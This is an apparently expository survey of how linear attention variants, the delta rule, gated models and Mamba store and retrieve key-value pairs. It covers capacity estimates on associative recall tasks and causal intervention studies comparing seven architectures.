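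| k₁ rebound to v₃ | k₁ | v₁ + 0.6v₂ + v₃ | v₃ |
| k₁ rebound to v₃ | k₂ | 0.6v₁ + v₂ + 0.6v₃ | −0.38v₁ + 0.64v₂ + 0.6v₃ |

The delta rule always returns the most recent value exactly, but similar keys still interfere, mainly corrupting older values. Writing under k₂ reduced the share of v₁ to 0.64, and rebinding k₁ then damaged the value under k₂.

Schlag and colleagues tested rebinding with 40 writes to 20 possible keys, where the correct answer was the latest value. The plain sum failed, while the delta rule learned the task. The delta rule also improved language models trained on Wikipedia articles. For models with about 90 million parameters, perplexity (lower is better) was 33.0 with the plain sum, 31.5 with the delta rule and 29.6 for a Transformer. When the state was not reset between segments, perplexity rose above 260 with the plain sum but fell to 29.4 with the delta rule. A Transformer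 with its window cut to the same memory size had a perplexity of 65.5, though it overtook the delta rule when its memory was 16 times larger.

### What each update erases

Later models combine the delta rule with a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a factor α that depends on the current token. The gate has either one factor per head, which weakens all stored pairs equally, or one per key channel (entry of the key vector), which can weaken pairs by different amounts depending on their keys. In the example, a factor of 0 for the first channel and 1 for the second would delete v₁, because k₁ uses only the first channel, and leave v₂ readable through the second at 0.64 of its strength.

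The table uses the form in which S multiplies the query directly. S on the right-hand side is the old state, and Diag(α) is the diagonal matrix of channel factors. Songlin Yang and colleagues introduced gated linear attention (GLA), DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet in these forms. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) comes from the team behind the Kimi models, and RWKV-7 comes from a separate line of recurrent language models. Lindqvist and Orvieto list all of these rules and several related ones.

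| Model | New state | What it erases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S+vk^{\top}$ | Nothing |
| GLA | $S\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)+vk^{\top}$ | A share of each key channel, across all pairs |
| DeltaNet | $S(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | What the memory returns for the new key |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha S(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | The same as DeltaNet, plus an equal share of everything in the head |
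| KDA | $S\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | A share of each key channel, then what remains under the new key |
| RWKV-7 | $S\,[\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)-\hat k(a\odot\hat k)^{\top}]+vk^{\top}$ | A share of each key channel, plus what the memory returns for a second version of the key |

In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA, β controls both erasing and writing, so a layer that writes weakly also erases weakly. RWKV-7 separates the two by erasing with per-channel strengths a (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication) and writing the new pair without multiplying by a. Mamba-2 uses GLA's update with one α for the whole head.

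On MQAR, no pair is safe to discard, so a gate works best at a value close to 1. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such values.

### How many pairs a state holds

Lindqvist and Orvieto compared these designs, except RWKV-7, on MQAR, changing only the update rule. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. With a state of 1,024 entries, the linear models approached 32 correctly retrieved pairs. Softmax attention solved every setting. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best among the linear models, while those with forget gates learned more slowly and gradually caught up.

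They then varied the size of the state and found that plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieve about one pair for every 32 state entries. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs beyond that, which is consistent with interference building up. For plain linear attention, they also kept the state size fixed and varied the rest of the model, from 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters, from one to 16 heads, and with keys up to four times longer or shorter than values. Capacity stayed about the same in most versions. The largest exceptions were narrow models with large states and some models with few heads and very different key and value lengths.

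With a vocabulary of 32,768, capacity fell to one pair per 36 entries. We expect such a drop from the counting argument, because each value now carries 14 bits instead of 12. In both cases, the state stores a little under 0.4 bits of value information per entry.

That is far below the theoretical limit. By the counting argument, twelve 32-bit numbers would be enough for 32 pairs, but the models needed 1,024, about 85 times as many. The gap arises because the bound allows any encoding, while linear attention has to recover a value with one matrix multiplication. Extra precision in the entries doesn't remove the overlap between keys.

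These capacities also seem to conflict with the limit of d orthogonal keys. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer of the size they use in language models, with eight heads that each hold a 128-by-128 matrix, or 131,072 entries in total. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them and plain linear attention 3,018. Their formula had predicted about 3,600. Eight heads can hold only 1,024 orthogonal keys, even if every head stores different pairs.

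The two limits differ because returning a value vector exactly requires orthogonal keys, while MQAR only requires the result to resemble the right value more than any other. We can roughly estimate how many pairs this allows by treating keys and values as random unit vectors with d entries. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d in size. When the model compares the retrieved vector with a wrong candidate, each stored pair contributes an error of about 1/√d for the key times 1/√d for the value, or 1/d. The signs are random, so the errors from N pairs add up to about √N/d, which is √(N/S) if S is the number of state entries, d².

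With one pair per 32 entries, this typical error is 0.18, and the right value scores 1. The largest error among the roughly 4,000 wrong candidates is about 3.5 times the typical one, or 0.6, so the right value usually scores highest. With one pair per 16 entries, the largest error is about 0.9 and mistakes become common. A trained model doesn't use random vectors, but the estimate is close to the measured capacity. It also explains why the number of state entries matters much more than their arrangement.

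### Copying with one layer

Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the comparison on a copying task with random tokens. They gave the model the correct previous tokens at each step and froze the state during copying, so the test measures only what the layer stored while reading. In small models, all six update rules copied about one token correctly per 30 state entries, within roughly 6% of plain linear attention. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, the same preference for recent pairs as in the two-key example. Plain linear attention and channel-wise GLA were slightly more accurate on the first 16.

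The rules drew apart in a larger layer with 131,072 state entries, which had to copy 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Update rule | Forget gate | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | 91.4% | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | None | 90.4% | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | One factor per head | 88.0% | 3,605 |
| GLA | One factor per head | 83.7% | 3,428 |
| GLA | One factor per channel | 66.8% | 2,738 |
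| KDA | One factor per channel | 48.5% | 1,988 |

The two models with channel-wise forgetting did worst because they had learned to discard part of their memory. In GLA, 31% of the key channels lost half their content in less than one token, and in KDA 44% did. Nearly all the other channels kept at least 96% of theirs over the whole string. That left GLA with about 89 usable channels out of 128 per head (70%) and KDA with about 72 (56%). These shares are close to the models' relative performance, since GLA achieved 73% of what plain linear attention did and KDA 54% of what DeltaNet did. The loss of channels therefore seems to account for most of the gap.

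The gates with one factor per head had learned to forget almost nothing, and fixing their factors at one left accuracy unchanged. The same change lowered accuracy to 58.4% for channel-wise GLA and 0.4% for KDA. The rest of each of these two networks had evidently adapted to the erasing, so turning it off after training doesn't recover the lost capacity. Because these models' states were as large as the others', Lindqvist and Orvieto conclude that the models failed to learn to retain information. Each measurement comes from a single training run, and the ranking doesn't carry over to ordinary text, where KDA was the strongest of their linear models overall.

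### A third dimension

If capacity depends on the number of state entries, the obvious remedy is a bigger state. Longer keys and values or more heads provide one, but they also enlarge the learned matrices that produce these vectors. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, get around this with a second, short key k′ for each token and a second query q′. The state becomes a three-dimensional block to which the layer adds the product of both keys and the value. Reading it gives

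$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q_t)\,(k'_j\cdot q'_t)\,v_j$$

The interference from a stored pair is now proportional to the product of its two keys' overlaps with the query's keys. In the two-key example, if the second keys overlapped by 0.5, a query for k₁ would return v₁ + 0.3v₂ instead of v₁ + 0.6v₂. If the second key has E entries, the state is E times as large and can hold E times as many orthogonal key combinations.

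Sieberling and colleagues tested this on MQAR with 32 to 4,096 pairs, using two-layer models without convolutions, forget gates or the delta rule. Each doubling of E roughly doubled the number of pairs a model could handle. At E = 16, the state was 16 times as large and stored about 16 times as many pairs, with only 8% more parameters outside the token embeddings.

The gain was smaller in language models of about 380 million parameters. Quadrupling the state of Gated DeltaNet in this way raised its average score on six recall-heavy tasks from 26.2 to 31.1. Other ways of quadrupling the state gave scores of 27.3 to 28.5, and a Transformer of the same size scored 41.6. But on long books, the enlarged model predicted the text between tokens 16,000 and 64,000 slightly better than the Transformer, with a perplexity of 13.79 against 13.92. The enlarged model's state uses as much memory as the Transformer's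 cache after 2,000 tokens.

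## Mamba on associative recall: the learned circuit and its capacity

Mamba also keeps its memory in a matrix, but its layer has more parts than a linear attention layer. Gu and Dao (2023) gave early evidence that Mamba can use this memory for recall. In their induction test, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and return the token after it. Mamba trained on 256-token sequences with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and it still solved the task on test sequences of about a million tokens, some 4,000 times the training length.

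That result shows how long Mamba can keep something, but little about how much it can keep. With 16 possible tokens, a list of what last followed each token has 16 entries of four bits each. That is 64 bits, or two 32-bit numbers, however long the text is. In *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) proved that the required size of a slightly modified Mamba layer likewise depends on the vocabulary and not on the text's length. For 16 possible tokens, their construction needs token vectors of 32 entries and 16 state numbers per channel. MQAR is a harder test of capacity because the list of pairs grows and the tokens come from a much larger vocabulary.

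### Mamba's equations

A Mamba block sends its input x, a vector with D entries, through two branches and multiplies the results:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(P_{\text{in}}\,x)),\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{SiLU}(P_{\text{gate}}\,x),\qquad y=P_{\text{out}}\,(\mathrm{SSM}(\hat x)\odot\hat z)$$

The matrix P_in widens the vector, usually to 2D entries, called channels. Conv is the short convolution, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The second branch, ẑ, is the gate.

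The state-space part first computes three quantities from the current token:

$$B_t=S_B\,\hat x_t,\qquad C_t=S_C\,\hat x_t,\qquad \Delta_t=\mathrm{SoftPlus}(S_\Delta\,\hat x_t)$$

B and C have N entries each, and Δ has one entry per channel, which SoftPlus makes positive. (The vector Cₜ has nothing to do with the token C in the examples.) Every channel c then updates its own N state numbers and reads from them:

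$$h^c_t=e^{\Delta^c_t A^c}\odot h^c_{t-1}+\Delta^c_t\,\hat x^c_t\,B_t,\qquad \hat y^c_t=h^c_t\cdot C_t$$

The entries of A are learned negative numbers, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1. When the step size Δ is close to zero, the channel keeps its old content and writes almost nothing. When Δ is large, the channel forgets its old content and writes strongly.

Together the channels form a matrix with 2D rows and N columns, or 2,048 numbers for D = 64 and N = 16. In linear attention terms, x̂ is the value vector, B the key vector and C the query vector. Mamba computes all three from the same convolution, whereas Mamba-2 uses a separate convolution for each.

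### The circuit step by step

Koren and colleagues looked for the smallest part of this block that still performs recall. They removed the gate, the nonlinear functions, the step size and the decay, which leaves

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+\hat x_t\,B_t^{\top},\qquad \hat y_t=h_t\,C_t$$

This is plain linear attention with a convolution in front of it. They then wrote down weights that let a single such layer solve MQAR.

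In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the answer is 3. The input matrix makes two copies of each token's vector. A convolution of width two leaves one copy in place and shifts the other copy one position later, so the result, x̂, holds the previous token in its first half and the current token in its second. At position 4, x̂ contains C and 3.

The matrix S_B takes only the first half, so B encodes the C. The layer adds the outer product of x̂ and B to the state, which stores the 3 under the address C. This is the binding step, and it happens at the value token. The same operation runs at every position:

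| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token the layer stores | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Address it stores it under | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

The matrix S_C takes the second half of x̂ instead. At position 9 the current token is C, so the query vector encodes C and matches the address at position 4. Multiplying the state by this vector returns the whole x̂ from that position, which encodes both C and 3. The output matrix keeps the second half, and the model's last layer compares it with every token in the vocabulary and predicts 3.

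In Mamba, the convolution supplies the bottom row of the table, which the previous-token head writes in a Transformer. A product of two vectors in the state does the matching that the induction head does through the softmax. Koren and colleagues' circuit therefore performs induction in the broad sense, with separate binding and retrieval steps.

If every token has its own entry in every vector, so that D = N = V for a vocabulary of V tokens, no two tokens overlap and recall is perfect. The useful half of the state is then a V-by-V table with a 1 for each pair that appeared in the context. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries, too many for a practical layer.

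### Compressing the table

The remedy is to give tokens vectors with few entries that overlap a little. For any n unit vectors and any permitted error ε, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that a linear map can reduce them to a number of entries proportional to ln n/ε² and change no dot product by more than ε. The proof draws the map at random and shows that it works with positive probability. Because the number of entries grows with the logarithm of n, going from 1,024 tokens to 50,000 at the same ε raises it by only 56%.

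Koren and colleagues use the lemma twice. The embedding shortens each token to a vector e with D entries, which serves for values. S_B and S_C shorten it again to a vector k with N entries, which serves for keys and queries. After the query token xₜ, the model's score for a candidate token u is

$$\text{score}_t(u)=\sum_{j\le t}\big(k(x_{j-1})\cdot k(x_t)\big)\,\big(e(x_j)\cdot e(u)\big)$$

For the correct pair and the correct candidate, both products are close to 1. Every other stored pair adds the product of two small overlaps, as in the estimate for linear attention. This product is typically about 1/√(ND), or 0.03 for N = 16 and D = 64.

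Koren and colleagues call the state a hash table. An ordinary hash table computes a short code from each key and uses it as a storage address. Here the code is the vector k. The layer stores a value by multiplying it with the code of its key, and looks up a value by comparing the query's code with the codes in the state. An ordinary table puts each item in one place, but the Mamba layer spreads every pair over all N columns. Keys with similar embeddings also get similar codes. These operations are those of linear attention, and the hash-table view mainly adds the mathematics of compression.

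Guaranteeing recall for every possible list takes a large state. For one query after F pairs, Koren and colleagues derive from the lemma the condition ε_v + ε_k + 2F·ε_v·ε_k < ½, where ε_v and ε_k are the permitted errors for values and keys. With 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens and equal errors, D and N would each have to be about 2,900. That exceeds the vocabulary size, so the uncompressed table would be smaller. The condition assumes that all the errors point the same way. In practice most of them cancel, and trained models succeed at far smaller sizes.

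### Evidence that training finds the circuit

The weights of a trained model will rarely look like the ones in the construction, because rotating all token vectors and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes the weights but not the output. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the matrices together until these rotations cancelled. This leaves two combined tables, which fully determine the output of the linear model.

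The first table shows how strongly a query matches a stored position. Each side can use its previous or current token, giving four combinations. In models trained on MQAR, only the match between the query's current token and the stored position's previous token was clearly different from zero. The second table shows what the layer returns, and only the stored position's current token mattered there. Both results agree with the construction.

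Unlike the construction with random vectors, the trained models placed keys and values in perpendicular directions. The layer also stores useless entries, such as the C under the address 2 in the table above. If the vector for 2 is perpendicular to all keys, no query retrieves that entry, so it causes no interference. In effect, training halves the number of interfering entries.

The raw state has no visible pattern, but when Koren and colleagues mapped its rows and columns back to the vocabulary, it resembled the ideal table, with high entries for pairs that had appeared in the context.

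An ablation experiment tested which parts of the full block recall needs, starting from a one-layer Mamba without layer normalization and removing components one after another. The task had 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128, with D = 64 and N = 16. Accuracy was 100% in all five training runs, and it stayed there after the removal of the decay, then the gate, then the activation function after the convolution. Shortening the convolution from four tokens to two also made no difference. Reducing it to one token, which removes the mixing, lowered accuracy to 6%, or about one in 16. This suggests that the state still held the values but had lost their keys, so the model could only guess among them.

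A layer may also fail after a part is removed because training became harder, and researchers disagree about whether the layer without the convolution fails at every learning rate. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe (2025) studied how Mamba's components affect training stability as well as performance.

The analysis of the weights is strong evidence of how the linear model works, but that model had few other ways to do the task. With one layer and a two-token convolution, it can combine C and 3 before writing to its state only at the position of the 3. Full Mamba's longer convolution allows other arrangements, and causal tests of full Mamba models suggest that the association appears at the query.

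### How many pairs fit

Koren and colleagues turn the overlap estimate into a formula for accuracy. The correct token scores about 1. The scores of the others vary around zero, for two reasons. The F stored pairs each add an error of about 1/√(ND) with a random sign, which together give a variance of F/(ND). The correct value's vector also overlaps with the vectors of other tokens, which adds 1/D. The total variance is

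$$\sigma^2=\frac{F}{ND}+\frac1D=\frac{F+N}{ND}$$

The largest of V random errors is around σ√(2 ln V), so the answer is right if the score of the correct token, which has an error of its own, is above that level. This gives

$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aF+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The constant a is 1 for a single query. It rises to about 5/4 in MQAR because random filler tokens between the queries sometimes look like new pairs, and the layer stores those as well.

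For N = 16, D = 64, V = 1,024 and 16 pairs, the first root is √(1,024/32) = 5.66 and the second is 3.72. Their difference is 1.93, which gives an accuracy of 0.97. With 64 pairs, the first root falls to √(1,024/80) = 3.58 and accuracy falls to 0.44. The table shows how quickly recall declines at these dimensions as the number of pairs grows.

| Pairs | One query, linear model (a = 1) | MQAR, linear model (a = 5/4) | MQAR, full Mamba (a = 5/8) |
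|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| 32 | 81% | 71% | 95% |
| 64 | 44% | 32% | 71% |
| 128 | 15% | 9% | 32% |

When F is much larger than N, accuracy depends almost entirely on ND/F, so the required state grows in proportion to the number of pairs, as does the minimum from the counting argument. At a vocabulary of 8,192 and 90% accuracy on MQAR, the formula gives about 38 entries of D × N per pair, close to the 32 state entries per pair that plain linear attention needed in experiments with the same vocabulary. Mamba's full state is twice as large as D × N because it also stores the half of x̂ that holds the previous token, which the output matrix discards.

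Koren and colleagues tested the formula by training linear models on a grid of values for D and N, both with one query and on MQAR. The accuracies fell close to a single curve when plotted against the first root. They also tried vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, with one pair for every four tokens, D = 150 and N = 75. Accuracy followed the predicted shape but dropped somewhat faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts. The fitted slopes were between 1.18 and 1.56, compared with 1 in the theory.

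The agreement has two qualifications. First, the formula comes from the linear model, and full Mamba follows the same curve only with *a* about half as large, a value chosen to fit the data. Halving *a* raises recall of 64 pairs from 32% to 71% (last column of the table). The parts that Koren and colleagues removed therefore add considerable capacity, even though none of them is necessary and they stress how similar the two models are. The theory doesn't explain this gain.

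Second, they trained each model three to five times and kept the best result to learn whether a solution exists at a given size. A single training run will sometimes do worse than the formula predicts.

### More layers and more heads

Koren and colleagues prove that Λ simplified layers with N state numbers per channel can recall as well as a single layer with ΛN, so ΛN replaces N in the formula. Each layer does its own lookup, with its own state and key codes, and adds the result to a running total, in which the right value adds up while the errors partly cancel. The trained models matched this closely. On one version of MQAR, accuracy was about 38% for one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3.

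Mamba-2 divides its state among heads, and what the heads share matters more than how many there are. Koren and colleagues compared four arrangements at fixed D and N:

- The heads share keys and queries and split the value vector among them. Recall equals that of a single head. Mamba-2 uses this arrangement.
- The heads share the value vector and either the keys or the queries. The layer then has to squeeze the value into D/M entries for M heads, and recall gets worse.
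- Every head has its own keys, queries and part of the value. Recall can improve up to the level of a single head with MN state numbers per channel, but the layer needs more parameters.

For the earlier example with 16 pairs, one query and four heads, the formula gives 97% for Mamba-2's arrangement, 19% with a shared value vector, and up to 99.9% with separate keys and queries. Dao and Gu had also found that language models using either arrangement with a shared value vector predicted text worse than those using the one they adopted. This doesn't prove recall was the cause, since the arrangements differ in other ways.

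### Other circuits in the same block

A Mamba block can run other circuits besides Koren and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues constructed exact solutions to MQAR for three versions of the block. The table gives the sizes up to constant factors, for F pairs and V possible values.

| Version | Size of token vectors | State numbers per channel | How the query selects the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | F + log V | F | C picks out the key's own column |
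| Mamba-2 | log F + log V | log F | C matches compressed keys |
| Mamba with a fixed state rule | F log V | 1 | The gate lets through the key's own block of channels |

The last version replaces the input-dependent B, C and Δ with constants, as in the earlier model S4D. It still solves the task because the convolution can bind and the gate can retrieve, much as in the H3 layer of Fu and colleagues. Recall therefore doesn't require input-dependent parameters, but they save space.

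Huang and colleagues trained all three versions with up to 32 pairs and took the best of seven runs. Models reached 100% accuracy only when their token vectors were about as long as the constructions require, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the constructions' sizes are tight. That conclusion is hard to support for Mamba-2 on long lists, because the size of its state is the length of the token vector times the numbers per channel. This product grows only with powers of logarithms, while the counting argument requires growth in proportion to F. At a fixed precision, the construction must therefore fail once the list is long enough, and 32 pairs are too few to show this.

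For Mamba, the construction gives every key its own column, while the models Koren and colleagues trained compress the keys. Their one-layer Mamba handled 512 possible keys perfectly with N = 32 and D = 64, where a column for each key would require N = 512. Each new pair changed all columns of the state, and they had to undo the compression of both keys and values to make the stored pairs visible. The two findings may be compatible, because Huang and colleagues used only as many possible keys as pairs, and their Mamba models had twice as many columns as keys, so the models did not have to compress.

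### Keeping and replacing pairs

None of these constructions has to forget anything, because MQAR never changes a pair. Over long texts, though, even an unchanged pair can fade. Huang and colleagues calculate how much an input at position j still affects the state at a later position t. With a fixed decay rate λ, the effect shrinks as e^(−λ(t−j)). In Mamba it shrinks as e^(−λΣΔ), where ΣΔ is the sum of the step sizes in between, so the model can almost stop the decay by making Δ nearly zero on irrelevant tokens. For half of a stored item to survive a million tokens, as in the 2023 induction test, λΔ has to average less than about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per token.

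One test of this was a task in which the model had to output the fifth token of a random sequence of 50. The models had no convolution and no gate. Mamba scored 100% when its input included each token's position and 8% when it didn't, while S4D scored 8% or 9% in both cases. As the sequences got longer, the trained decay factors moved toward 1. In Mamba they were mostly near 0 before the fifth token and near 1 from then on, so the layer cleared its state until that token arrived. S4D uses the same factors at every step, so it couldn't do this.

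To replace one key-value pair among many, a layer has to clear the state column that holds the key's old value. Mamba can't do this with Δ, because it has one Δ per channel, and channels are the rows of the state, which hold the entries of the value vectors. A large Δ therefore erases an entry for all keys at once. Huang and colleagues built a variant in which Δ varies along the N columns, and proved that it solves a harder induction task, where every token is both a key and a value and the model has to return the token that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current one. In experiments, the variant matched or beat Mamba at every vocabulary size tested, from 5 to 80 tokens. But the proof assigns a column to each token of the vocabulary. If the model compresses its keys, clearing one column damages all of them, the same problem that channel-wise forget gates had in linear attention.

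Le Corre, Huang and Bietti also studied forgetting in a 2025 workshop paper, *How Does Mamba Perform Associative Recall?* According to Koren and colleagues, the paper probes a simplified Mamba on MQAR with a small vocabulary and identifies write, read and forget behaviours, but does not examine how much the model can store.

Koren and colleagues tested replacement on linear models, which have no decay. Each key appeared several times with different values, and the model had to return the last one. A single layer was right about half the time with two values per key and a third of the time with three, as if it picked one of them at random. Like plain linear attention, it only adds up the values stored under the same address. When the same total state was divided over more layers, the models could return the latest value. Koren and colleagues propose that the first layer reads out the old value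 and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old one. That would be the delta rule, spread over two layers that each only add. Their only evidence is the accuracy, so the models may use the second layer in some other way.

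## Seven architectures compared by causal intervention

Koren and colleagues read Mamba's circuit from its weights, which was possible because they had reduced the layer to a few matrices. Interventions on a running model don't need this simplification, and the same test works for any architecture. Arora, Rathi and colleagues applied one to seven architectures that they had trained on the same recall task. (The lead author here is Aryaman Arora. *Zoology* comes from a group led by Simran Arora.)

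### Restoring one activation

An interchange intervention replaces one internal activation of a model with the value it takes on another input. If the output changes, the model uses the information in that activation. Arora and colleagues start with a text that the model completes correctly, such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the answer is 3. They then corrupt the key by swapping the first C for another token:

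A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C

Nothing in the corrupted text links C to 3, so the model should now give 3 a low probability. In the last step, the researchers run the model on the corrupted text again, but replace its activation at one position with the one from the original text. If the probability of 3 returns to its old level, that activation contained the missing information.

The main experiments used two-layer models. The researchers made the replacement at the input to the second layer and tried it at three positions.

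| Position restored | If the answer comes back |
|---|---|
| Key (the first C) | The first layer has left C where it was, and the second layer does the whole job |
| Value (the 3) | The first layer has already brought C to the 3, and the second layer retrieves it |
| Query (the last C) | The first layer has already fetched the answer |

Arora and colleagues take recovery at the value as evidence of induction, because the previous-token head in a Transformer writes C at that position. Recovery at the key or the query means a single layer has found the answer, which they call direct retrieval.

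This test only detects what passes from one layer to the next. If a layer binds C to 3 in its own recurrent state and then retrieves the 3 itself, the result looks like direct retrieval, even though the binding happened before the query arrived.

### The seven architectures

All seven models share the same frame of token-mixing layers, with a feed-forward network after each one except in Mamba.

- Attention is ordinary softmax attention with one head per layer.
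- BaseConv, from *Zoology*, is a minimal gated convolution, with a filter of three tokens in the first layer and one as long as the text in the second.
- Based alternates a short BaseConv layer with a linear attention layer, whose function φ approximates the exponential in the softmax.
- DeltaNet is linear attention with the delta rule.
- H3 is Fu and colleagues' layer, which combines two state-space models with gates.
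- Hyena is a gated convolution with long filters, which a small network generates.
- Mamba is the full block with its usual convolution over four tokens.

Arora and colleagues call the last six "SSMs". Hazy Research's *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* (2024) uses narrower categories, classifying H3 and Hyena as gated convolutions, Based as linear attention and only Mamba as a selective state-space model.

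### Recall of 32 pairs

Each text contained 32 random key-value pairs, a divider token and one query. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and no token served as both key and value. The researchers trained each model for 16 passes over about 100,000 texts and kept the best learning rate for each architecture and width (the number of entries in a token's vector). The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the models gave to the right answer on 320 new texts.

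| Architecture | Width 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Based | 21.8 | 92.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Mamba | 6.5 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 1.1 | 66.7 | 85.3 | 55.5 | 84.8 |
| Hyena | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| H3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

A model that stored the 32 values without their keys and picked one at random would reach 3.1% accuracy. H3 scores below that at every width, although it had nearly solved Fu and colleagues' much easier test.

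Limited memory doesn't explain all of these numbers. DeltaNet was much worse at width 128 than at 64, and a larger state can't hold less, so training must have gone worse. Mamba's shortfall looks like a training problem too. If the models had Mamba's usual 16 state numbers per channel, Koren and colleagues' formula for a single linear layer gives about 99% at width 128 and almost 100% at 256. The trained two-layer models reached 88.7% and 90.3%. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba also got more queries right than a two-layer one (96.25% compared with 91.25%). Training difficulty would also fit the finding in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* that Mamba learns recall much more easily when it starts from weights that resemble attention.

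### Where the answer reappears

At width 256, the interventions gave these probabilities for the right answer, again in percent.

| Architecture | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
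| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In Attention and Based, restoring the value position recovers the entire effect, while restoring either of the other two positions recovers none of it. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, only the query position matters. BaseConv and H3 have learned too little for the test to be informative.

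One Mamba model, of width 32, differed from the rest. Restoring the key raised the probability from 3.2% to 70.9%, close to the original 74.4%, while restoring the query had almost no effect. The second layer retrieves the answer in this model, so models with the same architecture and training method can perform retrieval in different places.

One-layer models provide a check that doesn't depend on interventions. If Attention and Based need one layer to bind and another to retrieve, they should fail with only one, and they did. Mamba and Hyena performed no worse with one layer. In three-layer models, Mamba and Hyena usually retrieved in the first layer, though some Mamba models used the last, while Attention and Based mostly used the second.

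The researchers had mistakenly configured every architecture with the position information that only the attention model should have received, so they also tested the models without it. Attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%, presumably because a head needs position information to pick out the previous token. The other architectures generally did better.

Arora and colleagues link the direct-retrieval models' weaker recall to Jelassi and colleagues' proof that models with a fixed-size state can't copy long strings. But the proof applies to Based too, because its linear attention layer has a fixed-size state, so it can't explain why Based does better than Mamba. Also, 32 pairs are far too few for either model to reach the limit.

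### Inside Mamba's layer

Based and Mamba both contain a short convolution, so Arora and colleagues suspected that it does the binding in both. They trained Mamba models with filters of four, three, two and one tokens, and others with no convolution. Accuracy jumped when the filter grew from one token to two, the shortest length that gives a position information about the token before it. Models with a one-token filter or none failed to learn the task. In an earlier version of the paper, longer filters also made Mamba more likely to retrieve in the first layer.

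When the researchers replaced the short filter in Based with one that spans the whole text, recall almost disappeared. A long filter could in principle act like a short one if it were zero everywhere except over the last few tokens, so the failure may mean only that training doesn't find such a filter. A short convolution is not enough by itself, since Hyena has one and recalls poorly.

These ablations show that Mamba needs the convolution, but they don't show what the convolution contributes. To find out, the researchers had to intervene inside the layer. They hadn't done this for the earlier version because Mamba's fast, hardware-specific code doesn't expose intermediate results. They loaded the trained weights into a plain implementation, confirmed that performance was the same, and repeated the key corruption, this time restoring the convolution's output.

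They expected to find information about the key at the value. Of ten trained models, only one (width 32, learning rate 0.01) had it there, and only in the second layer. In the other nine, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the next key (the F in the example) recovered the answer. Both positions are possible because of the filter's length.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
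| Token | C | 3 | F |
| Tokens inside a four-token filter | A 2 C | A 2 C 3 | 2 C 3 F |
| Tokens inside a two-token filter | 2 C | C 3 | 3 F |

With four tokens, the convolution still covers both C and 3 when it reaches the F, so the layer can wait one step before writing the pair to its state. The last pair in the list has no next key, but the divider token after it can serve the same purpose.

The state-space part then carries the pair until the query arrives and retrieves the 3. Restoring the convolution's output at the F shows that information about C enters the layer's memory at that point, but not how the layer encodes it, because in Mamba the same convolution output supplies the key, value and query vectors.

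### From direct retrieval to induction

In the earlier version of the paper, Arora and colleagues described Mamba's mechanism as direct retrieval, in contrast to the induction of Attention and Based. In the January 2026 revision, they added the convolution experiments and concluded that Mamba does perform induction, through its short convolutions instead of its state-space part. They still write in the revised abstract that the SSMs seem to compute the associations only at the end, in a single layer.

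Both statements can be true because they use different definitions of induction. Mamba performs induction in the broad sense but not in the strict sense. It also fails the researchers' first test, which requires the association to appear at the value between the two layers.

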